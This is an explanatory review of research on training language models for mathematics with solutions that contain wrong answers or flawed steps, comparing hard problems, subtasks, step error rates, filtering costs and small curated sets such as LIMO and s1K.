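To collect wrong solutions, He, Yin and Peng had language models attempt every problem and subtask three times. They discarded those the models got right all three times and kept one wrong attempt at each of the rest, which left 67,328 subtasks. A model had therefore failed even the "easy" subtasks at least once. Such a filter can also raise the share of problems with wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, but a human check of 60 hard problems found only one unsatisfactory reference solution.

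They then varied the share of wrong solutions in each set from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, which gave 11 versions of each. The student was Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, already fine-tuned on 164,162 elementary-school, middle-school and easier competition problems. They trained a copy of this student on each version for two passes through the data, then tested it on five sets of problems: 500 from MATH, 213 from olympiads, 163 from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, 220 from the American SAT, and 118 from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam.

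### Wrong answers did little damage

The student trained on hard solutions with 90% wrong answers scored 44.8% on MATH, about 11 points more than the student trained on subtask solutions with 10% wrong answers. With 500 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two scores is about six points, so the MATH result is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The student trained on hard solutions also scored 16.9 points higher on the Gaokao problems, and it scored higher on the other three tests.

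The share of wrong answers hardly mattered. On MATH, the best and worst hard versions differed by 4.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The subtask versions differed by 9.4 points.

This result would be very strange if the student had learned only from the final answers. Under the squared rule for open-ended questions, a label that is wrong 90% of the time is worth 0.01 of a clean one, so the 42,274 hard solutions should have been worth about 420 correct ones. They were evidently worth much more.

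Part of the explanation is that some of the "wrong" solutions were correct. When people checked 60 of those for the hard problems, only 54 qualified as wrong, and most of the other six were correct. The share of wrong solutions, nominally 90%, was therefore probably a little over 80%. That is still far too many for the result to make sense if only the correctness of the answers mattered.

### Counting the wrong steps

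He, Yin and Peng looked for the explanation in the solutions' individual steps. They didn't count a step as bad if it correctly continued from an earlier wrong number. In a small sample, wrong solutions to the hard problems averaged 1.36 bad steps out of 13.08, so a student trained on them was mostly imitating valid steps.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers had four other models attempt each hard problem once: Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-turbo, and two versions of Cohere's Command-R. These models got 82% to 91% of the answers wrong, so the researchers could compare each with a GPT-4o-mini set that had about the same outcome error rate. They also counted the bad steps in 60 wrong solutions from each teacher. GPT-4o-mini's step error rate was 11.7%, and the others' ranged from 30.2% to 62.6%.

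The student trained on Command-R-2024-08's solutions scored 32.8% on MATH, compared with 44.8% for the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, although Command-R's outcome error rate was slightly lower (87.7% versus 90%). Command-R's step error rate was 40.0%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions, about 18% of which had correct answers, produced a weaker student than a GPT-4o-mini set in which every solution was nominally wrong.

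In another comparison, students trained on hard solutions from one of three teachers, mixed with the same subtask solutions, 10% of which were wrong. Scores mostly fell as the step error rate rose.

| Teacher for the hard problems | Step error rate | MATH | Olympiad | Indian entrance exam | Gaokao | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 46.8% | 19.2% | 8.7% | 37.3% | 61.0% |
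| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 30.2% | 31.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 54.5% |
| Command-R-2024-03 | 62.6% | 24.6% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 47.7% |

The subtasks alone had given a MATH score about 11 points below 44.8%, or about 34%. Adding Llama-3-70B-Instruct's hard solutions therefore gained nothing, and adding Command-R-2024-03's lowered the student's score by about nine points. A developer could buy hard labels like these and end up with a worse model than if it had bought only the easy ones. On MATH, hard solutions seem to stop being useful somewhere between 12% and 30% bad steps.

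That range is a rough guide, because the teachers differed in writing style as well as step error rate, and may have skipped or explained different things. A cleaner experiment would add incorrect steps to one teacher's solutions and change nothing else, which He, Yin and Peng list as future work.

Counting bad steps also takes judgement. One of their examples gives sin(α − π/6) = 1/3 and asks for sin(2α − π/6) + cos 2α, which is 7/9. Command-R-2024-08 wrote an 11-step solution that ended in −2/3, and the annotators marked three steps as bad, a rate of 27%. Two of the steps they accepted treat sin α itself as 1/3. One could excuse these because they continue the confusion in the step before, but counting them as bad raises the rate to 45%.

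Correct answers can come with bad steps too. In another example, the task is to find the values of m for which x² + (m − 1)x + 1 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 2. The reference solution wrongly requires 2m + 3 to be at least zero. When m = −2, 2m + 3 is −1, but the equation still has a solution at about 0.38. The later steps don't use the requirement, and the final range is essentially right.

A student can learn bad reasoning steps without its test scores falling. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a mathematics experiment in which a student learned from a teacher whose traces were noisier than the student's own. The student's final answers on 1,319 questions were as accurate as before, but the share of bad steps in its solutions, as judged by another language model, rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. Reasoning could have worsened in a similar way across He, Yin and Peng's hard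 sets, even though the scores were flat.

### A 90%-wrong teacher with mostly sound steps

The main result combines a very high outcome error rate with a low step error rate, which He, Yin and Peng could produce because they chose which solutions to swap in. People who get nine out of ten problems wrong have usually misunderstood more than one line in each. The four teachers that actually got 82% to 91% of the answers wrong all had step error rates of at least 30%.

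GPT-4o-mini was also much stronger than the student, so a student trained on its failed attempts was still learning from a better mathematician, not from a supervisor who is out of their depth. The study is unclear about which model wrote the wrong hard solutions. They are attributed to GPT-4o, which is stronger still, in the description of the method, but to GPT-4o-mini in the later analysis.

Some evidence from weaker teachers supports the same conclusion. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, found that wrong solutions can help even when the teacher is smaller than the student, although their teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment that discarded the labels a weak teacher was least sure of. These were mostly on hard problems,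 so a stricter filter lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66. Beyond a certain strictness, the student's performance fell, even though the remaining labels were more reliable.

The step error rate of human experts' wrong solutions is largely unknown. A developer who has a second specialist check a sample of expert traces should ask that specialist to mark the wrong steps as well as the answer. A typical wrong trace is probably still worth training on if it has one error in 13 steps, but training on it may do harm if the expert chose the wrong method at the start.

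### Why the subtasks did worse

He, Yin and Peng suggest that step errors may also help explain why subtasks did worse than full problems at the same outcome error rate. Wrong subtask solutions averaged 1.14 bad steps out of 5.96, or 19%, nearly twice the share in wrong hard solutions.

But this can't explain the main result. If correct solutions have no bad steps, about 2% of all steps are bad in a subtask set with 10% wrong answers, compared with about 10% in a hard set with 90% wrong answers. The subtasks had lower rates of both wrong answers and bad steps, but still produced worse results.

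One likely reason is that they left out the work of putting the parts together. In the sequence problem, the subtasks supplied the common difference but did not include the final sum. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes when simpler problems can supervise harder ones and treats three sources of error separately. The answers to the parts must be reliable, the rule for combining them must be valid, and the combined problems must cover enough of the target. If a problem has three parts and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all three are right 73% of the time. A developer who combined them correctly would get a hard label with about 27% noise, far below 90%. But the student in He, Yin and Peng's experiment was trained only on the separate parts.

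Solution length may also have played a role, because a student that has just made two passes through six-step solutions may stop too early on a problem that needs 13. He, Yin and Peng checked for differences in style by comparing the wording of 200 hard problems with that of their subtasks, and found them similar. But they compared only the questions, so the check doesn't rule out an effect of short solutions.

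The hard set also had more steps in total, about 550,000 compared with 400,000 for the subtasks, calculated by multiplying the number of solutions by their average length. Even with 90% of its answers wrong, the hard set had roughly a quarter more good steps than the subtasks.

### What the two sets would have cost

The experiment matched the range of mathematics in the two sets by requiring every hard problem to have at least one subtask in the easy set and every subtask to come from a problem in the hard set. It did not control for cost. The easy set had 59% more solutions, so the two sets would cost the same if a hard solution cost 1.59 times as much as a subtask solution.

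The true ratio is probably higher. If teachers charge by the step, a hard solution costs about 2.2 times as much as an easy one, and the hard set costs 37% more than the easy set. If the ratio is 3.5, as between answers to MATH-500 and GSM8K questions, the hard set costs more than twice as much. A budget that covers the 67,328 subtask solutions would then cover only about 19,000 hard ones. The hard solutions might still have given better results, since halving such a large set often reduces accuracy only slightly, but nobody has run that comparison. At the 17-to-one ratio documented for graduate-level questions, the same budget would cover about 4,000 hard solutions.

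These figures are also based on the assumption that a developer can buy subtasks at school-level prices. Splitting a problem correctly usually requires someone who knows how to solve it, and GPT-4o-mini was given the correct full solution. A developer with that solution could train on it directly, and without it the split may be wrong. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) reports that 21.6% of the subproblems in its test failed at least one of three formal checks. He, Yin and Peng's reviewers found that 84 of 87 subtasks were well defined, but GPT-4o-mini had already filtered them using the full solution.

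A more realistic way to spend the budget on easy data would be to buy ordinary easy problems, but the student had already seen 164,162 of those. The experiment therefore tested which labels to add after a student has seen four easy problems for every hard one it is about to get. Many developers are in this position, because large sets of easy problems are free. For them, the result favours spending the money on solutions to hard problems, provided that the steps are mostly sound. It is much weaker evidence about a student that has seen no easy problems.

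### Mixing hard solutions with their own subtasks

He, Yin and Peng also trained students on both sets together. The table gives the average score over the five tests.

| Wrong answers in the hard set | Hard solutions only | With subtasks, none wrong | With subtasks, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.9% | 35.2% | 33.6% (doubtful) |
| 50% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 80% | 33.6% | 35.6% | 36.0% |

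A seventh mixture, with 80% wrong hard solutions and 40% wrong subtasks, averaged 34.5%. Every mixture scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than its hard solutions alone.

The doubtful entry has the same scores as the 80% hard-only set on all five tests, so one must be a copy of the other. The copy is probably in the mixture's column, because the hard-only scores on MATH reportedly spanned 4.6 points, exactly the difference between the 47.8% for the 50% set and the disputed 43.2%. If the copy is there, the real result for that mixture is missing.

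The study reports two sets of scores for the mixture with 80% wrong hard solutions and 10% wrong subtasks. Its SAT score is 66.8% in one set and 61.0% in the other, and its entrance exam scores differ too. The second set lowers its average from 36.0% to 34.6% and its advantage over the hard solutions alone from 2.4 points to 1.0. The study also gives two outcome error rates for Command-R-2024-03, 87.7% and 91.3%. These discrepancies don't affect the large differences between hard solutions and subtasks, but they matter for the gains from mixing, which are small.

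He, Yin and Peng highlight the mixture of 50% wrong hard solutions and 10% wrong subtasks, which beat the hard solutions alone by about four questions on MATH, two on the Gaokao and two on the SAT. The mixture got one fewer question right on the Indian entrance exam and the same number on the olympiad problems, so its total advantage was seven questions out of 1,214.

Adding subtasks raised the average from 35.4% to 36.0%. Two other ways of getting more out of the same hard problems lowered it. Doubling the number of passes through the hard solutions brought it down to 33.0%, and adding reworded copies brought it down to 34.6%. The subtasks therefore seem to add something that repetition doesn't, although differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

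*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later found that adding sub-questions from a specially trained model to the fine-tuning data did not improve the student models' mathematics. The same sub-questions helped when they guided the students during reinforcement learning. The students included Qwen models that were already instruction-tuned, so they may have had less to gain from fine-tuning than Llama-3-8B.

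The mixtures were also larger, since each added 67,328 solutions to the hard set. A fair test for a developer with a fixed budget would remove enough hard solutions to pay for the subtasks. If a model can produce subtasks almost for free from solutions the developer has already bought, they may be worth adding for a gain of a point or two. But the subtasks in these mixtures came from correct solutions, even where the hard set contained a wrong one. If half of a developer's hard solutions are wrong, subtasks made from them would repeat some of the mistakes.

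### Fitting this with the exam questions

The disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes partly from the labels, because their noise test used only answer keys. When a GPT-4o-mini solution was wrong, close to 90% of it was still right. The two results are compatible if student models learn from the correct steps and a wrong final answer does little harm.

The number of labels is just as important. Hase and colleagues used at most 320, while He, Yin and Peng used tens of thousands. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of examples and their difficulty, using reference solutions throughout. They sorted mathematics problems into seven groups by solution length and fine-tuned two Qwen models on between 1,000 and 128,000 examples from one group at a time. For any number of examples, problems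 of intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose with the number of examples. Adding more examples also stopped helping sooner when the problems were easy.

They explain this with a bound from learning theory. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap between a student's error on its training examples and its error on the test is at most

√(K / n) + D

where n is the number of examples, K measures how far training has to move the model from its starting point, and D measures how different the test problems are from the training problems. Harder training problems plausibly need a larger K, but they resemble a hard test more closely, so D is smaller. More examples reduce only the first term. Going from 160 examples to 42,274 makes it about 16 times smaller for the same K, and the mismatch D then matters most. Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem itself doesn't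 say that harder data increases K, so this is an interpretation and not a proof.

A test with artificial arithmetic problems supports the interpretation. The researchers could set the exact number of operations in each problem, and they tested students on problems with 2 to 20 operations. Training on relatively easy problems improved scores on easy test problems but lowered them on hard ones. The same may have happened to the students that trained on subtasks. Training on very hard problems lowered scores at every level of difficulty when there were too few examples, but began to help on hard test problems as the number of examples grew.

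The pattern doesn't hold across every dataset. In a preliminary comparison, Liu and colleagues divided 200,000 solutions into thirds by length, and the shortest third gave the best score on MATH-500, 71.7% compared with 69.0% for the longest. Each third had about 67,000 examples, which should have been enough for any benefit from harder examples to appear. But the longest solutions may have belonged to problems well above the level of MATH-500, and labels on problems harder than the target don't help a developer.

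Whether easy or hard problems make better training data can also depend on the training method. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning did better on hard mathematics problems when it trained without them.

At tutoring rates of $7 to $12, the developer with $10,000 could buy about 800 to 1,400 MATH-500-level answers, or fewer if the solutions have to be written out. This is at or below the smallest size that Liu and colleagues tested, where the easier groups did relatively well, and far below the 42,274 solutions that made the hard set successful here. But Liu and colleagues also found that the best difficulty rises with the strength of the starting model, and current models are much stronger than either Llama-3-8B or the Qwen models in their experiments.

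## Why solutions with wrong answers can still teach

The student model that He, Yin and Peng trained learned a lot from solutions that mostly ended in wrong answers, and the low step error rate probably explains only part of it. Other researchers have tested three explanations. The first is that most steps in a wrong solution are sound, and that a model learns another model's way of writing more easily than a person's. The second is that the form of a trace matters more than its content. The third is that wrong solutions may be worth keeping because they belong to the hardest problems, which a developer loses by throwing them out.

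"Wrong" has two meanings in these experiments. Some researchers trained students on traces that end in a wrong answer, although much of the reasoning may be sound. Others paired bad reasoning with a correct answer, so the student still saw the right answer to every problem. Results from one kind of experiment may not hold for the other.

### Sound steps in a familiar style

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared human traces with model-written ones. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from their main teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. When a problem had solutions with both right and wrong answers, they chose one of each at random. They fine-tuned smaller models on each kind of trace for ten passes.

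The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, MBPP (a set of short Python exercises), and Countdown (a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target). A wrong program in this experiment runs but fails at least one test. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Problems | Student | Human traces | Model traces, right answers | Model traces, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
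| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 38% | 21% |

On every dataset with human traces, these two students did better with wrong model-written ones. The advantage is large on GSM8K but doubtful on MATH, where Gemma's two-point gain is ten questions out of 500. The table shows each student's best score at any point in training. Averaged over all of training, however, Llama's MATH score was 15% with wrong traces and 17% with human ones. A third student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could solve 53% of the MATH problems before training. Its best score was 56% with human traces and 53% with wrong ones written by Gemma.

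The researchers measured how familiar each kind of text was to the student using its loss at the start of training, which is the average of −log p for each token. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the loss was 0.86 on human traces, 0.57 on model traces with right answers and 0.58 on model traces with wrong answers. This means the student gave the next token a typical probability of 42% in human traces and about 56% in model traces, whether or not the answer was right.

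They then had the large Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. This raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, which was better than with any other kind of trace. All three students also improved on MBPP. This is consistent with Kordi and colleagues' finding that MATH's human-written solutions harmed their students.

Familiarity may not be the whole reason. By another measure, perplexity, the paraphrases were only about 3% easier for the student to predict than the originals. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase also ends with the "Final Answer" line specified in the prompt, which the human solution lacks. Some of the gain may come from learning that format.

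A familiar style isn't enough by itself either. Gemma-2-2B's own solutions should be the most familiar to it, but its MATH score was only 19% after training on its correct solutions and 15% after training on its wrong ones. It learned more from the larger model's solutions, which presumably had fewer bad steps and included methods it didn't already use.

The researchers also read a small sample of traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT and a Qwen model. Thirteen of the 20 traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, while six of the 20 with right answers had faulty reasoning. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are nine ways to do this. One trace correctly split the choices into those with both algebra and geometry, only algebra, and only geometry, but miscounted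 two of these cases and got 15. Another counted the same three combinations three times and got nine. A filter that checks only the final answer would discard the first trace and keep the second.

To measure how much bad reasoning a student model can tolerate, researchers asked the teacher model for completely flawed solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make four gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of four, and ends with 9.26 lemons instead of three. The researchers mixed such solutions with correct ones and trained the student, Gemma-2-2B, on each mixture.

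| Completely flawed traces in the training set | MATH score |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before any training, the student solved 12% without examples in the prompt. Training on a set that was three-quarters nonsense therefore didn't improve the student, and training on pure nonsense made it worse, even though the nonsense was as familiar to the student as the correct traces. Training on ordinary wrong traces gave 19%, about what one would expect from a mixture with 20% nonsense, so these traces evidently contain a lot of usable reasoning.

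### Where the answer has to be right

In Countdown, training on traces with right answers worked about twice as well as training on traces with wrong answers, although both sets came from the same teacher and each contained 7,131 traces. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86. One solution is 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. The wrong trace contains a few attempted subtractions and ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31.

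Every operation in that last line is valid arithmetic, but the hard part is finding the right combination, and a wrong trace is an example of failing to find it. A long solution to a competition problem also exercises algebra, counting and many other skills, and it still demonstrates most of them correctly if it contains one mistake. Even so, training on the wrong Countdown traces raised Gemma-2-2B's score to 16%, from 6% with four worked examples in the prompt.

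Wrong traces did much more damage in a study of social bias. Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, had a DeepSeek reasoning model answer questions about short passages of text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its traces and tested the student on questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. Some of the test passages don't contain the answer, and the right response is then to say so. Before fine-tuning, the student got 42% of the questions about nationality right. Its score rose to 86% with traces that ended in right answers and to 70% with all traces, but fell to 14% with only wrong ones.

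A student that guessed among three answers, the two people in the passage and "not in the background", would get about a third right. A score of 14% suggests that the student learned a consistent mistake or a form of answer that the marking program rejected. Answering a question about a short passage also takes little more than finding the right sentence, so a trace that uses the wrong sentence contains little sound reasoning to learn from.

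Filtering did not hurt the student's performance in this case, because the student needed few examples. It scored 92% on the nationality questions when trained on a fifth of the correct traces, compared with 90% when trained on the full set in the same series of runs.

### Wrong reasoning before a right answer

The most radical evidence that form matters more than content comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the cells that a standard route-finding algorithm examined, and a correct path. In a second version of the data, each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the trace from an unrelated maze.

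On new mazes of the same type, a network trained on paths alone solved 10%, one trained on the correct traces solved 80%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83%. On another type of maze, the scores were 56% for the correct traces and 89% for the swapped ones. The swapped traces can't have taught the network how to search the maze it was given. Perhaps writing a long trace lets a network do more computation before it outputs a path, whatever the trace contains.

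But in a smaller dataset of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only a small share of the traces, and it began to recover only as that share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. If every trace is irrelevant, the network can learn to ignore the contents, whereas in a mixture it may rely on a useless trace. A developer's traces would be a mixture too, so the high score with only swapped traces is weak evidence that training would work on a set in which 20% of the reasoning is bad. The developer would also have a few hundred examples rather than half a million.

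Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test with pretrained models on three sets of questions. A question from one set lists a man's jobs with dates and asks who else employed him while he worked at a certain university. A program writes a short trace that names the type of question and the relevant fact. In the wrong version of the trace, both are wrong, but the right answer still comes after it. The other two sets are MARCO, which has real search queries with web passages, and bAbI, which has simple reasoning exercises.

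| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
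| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Wrong traces did better than correct ones in three rows and worse in four, including the row with the largest student. For a developer, it may be more useful to compare correct traces with answers alone. Correct traces clearly did better in only one row, so for most of these tasks an answer key would have been a better use of the budget.

These traces were very short, though, and contain the relevant fact but not the comparison of dates, the step a student might need to learn. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared them on the same date questions with long DeepSeek-R1 traces that all ended in right answers. The long traces gave the best results for three of four students. GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of those long traces did less well, and the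 short traces did worst, whether correct or not.

However, groups of 25 participants found the long traces harder to follow, rating them 3.3 to 3.5 out of five for ease, compared with 4.6 to 4.9 for the short correct ones. A reviewer who prefers a tidy solution to a specialist's rambling one may therefore be choosing the worse training text. But the long traces differ in content as well as form, because they include the reasoning that the short ones skip.

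Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) argued for the importance of structure in a paper subtitled "structure, not content, is what matters!". Chandra and colleagues cite it as evidence that the structure of long model-written traces affects how well a student reasons, but they add that in their own experiments, traces with similar structure but different wording led to quite different scores. Their lemonade test is also hard to reconcile with the claim that only structure matters, since the nonsense traces looked much like ordinary solutions and still made the student worse.

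Some of the written solutions in Humanity's Last Exam reached the right answer with bad reasoning. A filter that checks only final answers can't catch such solutions, and the evidence on how much harm they do is mixed.

### What filtering by final answer removes

A teacher makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, so discarding wrong solutions also makes the training set easier. In *Shape of Thought*, Gemma-2-27B-IT produced traces with right answers for 5,809 of the 7,500 MATH training problems. Filtering out wrong answers therefore removed 23% of the problems, presumably mostly the hardest ones.

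Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a filtered training set with an unfiltered one in *Hint Tuning*, which aimed to make a reasoning model write less. They had the model write new traces for 1,000 difficult problems, then cut each trace to the length a simpler model needed as a hint to reach the right answer. If no hint was enough, they kept the whole trace. They then trained the reasoning model on these traces.

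| Training set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 (a university-run contest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Only the 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Fan and colleagues think the filter removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set but only 8,300 in the filtered one. But training used at most 32,768 tokens of any trace, so the model can't have learned from the full length of the longest ones.

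This is weak evidence for keeping wrong solutions. Each test has 30 problems, so the full set's advantage is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. In the main results, which average 16 attempts at each problem, the same method scores 32.7% on HMMT instead of 53.3%, a difference as large as the full set's advantage. Both training sets also lowered the AIME score, and the full set only lowered it by less.

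The full set was also more than twice as large, and the researchers didn't train on a random sample of 421 traces to control for size. They varied the number of traces with another student, which scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME after training on 500 traces and 52.5% after 1,000. That suggests the size of the training set matters little here, but those scores also come from only 30 problems.

They don't make clear which kind of wrong trace they tested. Their discussion refers to wrong final answers, but their formula for building the training examples puts the reference answer after every trace. If they followed the formula, the model learned from flawed reasoning followed by correct answers.

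A study mentioned in the last section provides some support, since its students got worse when a strict filter left them with easier problems. In the bias experiment, by contrast, adding the wrong traces made the student worse, even though it made the training set larger.

### When discarding wrong solutions wastes money

The cost of filtering out wrong solutions depends on who wrote them and whether the right answers are already known. If a model writes the solutions and an answer key exists, a wrong solution costs a few cents, and the developer can have the model try again. A correct replacement is usually worth getting. With the same teacher, solutions with right answers gave better results on MBPP and Countdown for every student, and on MATH for Gemma-2-2B. Keeping a wrong solution is worth considering only when the model never solves the problem.

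Human traces are far more expensive to filter. Suppose the developer with $10,000 pays $50 for each hard trace. A specialist gets half of the problems right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time, so the error rate is again 30%. Without a filter, the money buys 200 traces, of which 140 have right answers.

To find the wrong ones, the developer pays a second specialist $25 to answer each problem and keeps only the traces where the two specialists agree. At $75 per problem, the budget covers 133. If the specialists make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer, they agree on 81% of the easier half and 25% of the harder half. That leaves 54 easier traces and 17 harder ones, at about $141 each. Harder problems now make up 24% of the traces, down from 50%, and the number of harder traces with right answers has fallen from 50 to 17.

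Whether this is a waste depends on how much the 60 wrong traces would have hurt. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B lost four points when every trace had a wrong answer, so it might lose only a point or two if 30% did. Cutting the training set by almost two-thirds could easily lower the score by more if the student is still improving with each extra trace. If it has stopped improving, as in the bias experiment, the smaller, cleaner set is better. That set is also safer for short tasks in which a wrong answer means the essential step was wrong.

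The kind of error also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that language models tolerate many isolated slips in their training traces but are very sensitive to logical errors that spoil every later step. Once the developer has paid for a second answer, it would make sense to have the two specialists find and correct the faulty step instead of discarding the whole trace.

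In all of these experiments, the wrong traces came from models or programs. A specialist's wrong solution contains a mistake and is also written in a style that is harder for students to learn, and none of these studies measured the combined effect. The developer could have a model paraphrase the specialists' traces for a few cents each. The developer could also train one copy of the student on all the traces and another on only those that passed the check, then compare them on a set of carefully checked questions.

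## What about a thousand hard worked solutions can do

The developer's $10,000 would buy about 200 specialist traces at $50 each. He, Yin and Peng's students needed tens of thousands of hard solutions, but two training sets from early 2025 suggest far fewer can be enough. LIMO has 817 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, and s1K has 1,000 problems in mathematics and science. A 32-billion-parameter chat model trained on either set did better on competition mathematics than OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length.

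### Building LIMO and s1K

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from tens of millions of problems, including school exercises, competition problems and past AIME papers. They dropped every problem that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then had stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, try the rest several times, and kept only the problems with a low success rate. Finally, they sampled from these to balance the topics and remove near-duplicates.

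For each remaining problem, they collected any official solutions, solutions by human experts, and attempts by DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models. They discarded solutions with wrong answers, then used rules and a language model to choose among the rest. They preferred solutions that spelled out the difficult steps, kept the easy steps short, and checked intermediate results often.

Few if any of the human solutions seem to have ended up in the training set. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) reports that the first LIMO model learned only from DeepSeek-R1's traces. For the second version, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three models wrote all the candidate solutions to 2,125 problems, and Ye and colleagues kept the 800 best problem-solution pairs.

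s1K contains 1,000 examples, chosen from 59,000 by combining measures of difficulty, diversity and quality. Google's Gemini generated the traces, and DeepSeek-R1 generated those in a later version, s1K-1.1. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives lengths of about 5,100 tokens for the Gemini traces, 10,000 for the DeepSeek-R1 traces and 7,100 for LIMO's. Most of the hard solutions in He, Yin and Peng's experiment had only about a dozen steps.

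Ye and colleagues compared LIMO with two much larger sets, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student each time. One set was 100,000 problems chosen at random from NuminaMath, which ranges from Chinese school exercises to international olympiad problems. The other had 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and was an early release from the project that *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes.

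| Training set | Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% | 32.3% |

Training on LIMO's 817 examples raised the untrained student's AIME score by about 41 points, to 57.1%, which is a very large gain for so few examples. The headline claim is a larger improvement, from 6.5%, because it compares LIMO with the student trained on NuminaMath. That training lowered the student's score on every test, and on GPQA it fell to the level of guessing.

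The OpenThoughts row probably understates what that set can do. Guha and colleagues report 44.1% on GPQA Diamond for a seven-billion-parameter student trained on the same release, so 42.9% is suspiciously low for a student more than four times as large. Other researchers who tested LIMO also got somewhat lower scores than its own paper reports. *The Signal is in the Steps* gives 89.6% on MATH and 62.6% on GPQA. It also gives 43.3% on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were probably too new to have leaked into the training data.

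The most interesting result for the developer is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on LIMO's 817 traces raised the student's score there by 19 points, or by about 15 if the lower outside score is right, even though the traces contain only mathematics and can't have taught it any chemistry.

### What the selection contributed

Three other sets of 1,000 examples were used to test whether the careful selection of s1K mattered. One was chosen at random, one had the longest traces, and one was chosen only for diversity. Training on these sets instead of s1K lowered the AIME 2024 score by about 30% on average. For a model that solves half of the 30 problems, that would be four or five fewer, so the result is suggestive but depends on very few questions. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over s1K.

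Ye and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty separately. They took 500 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH, 500 from its three harder levels and 500 from past AIME contests, and had DeepSeek-R1 solve all of them. The student trained on AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, a gain of 16 points from the choice of problems alone. It also did best on MATH-500, with 91.2%, even though the other two sets came from MATH itself.

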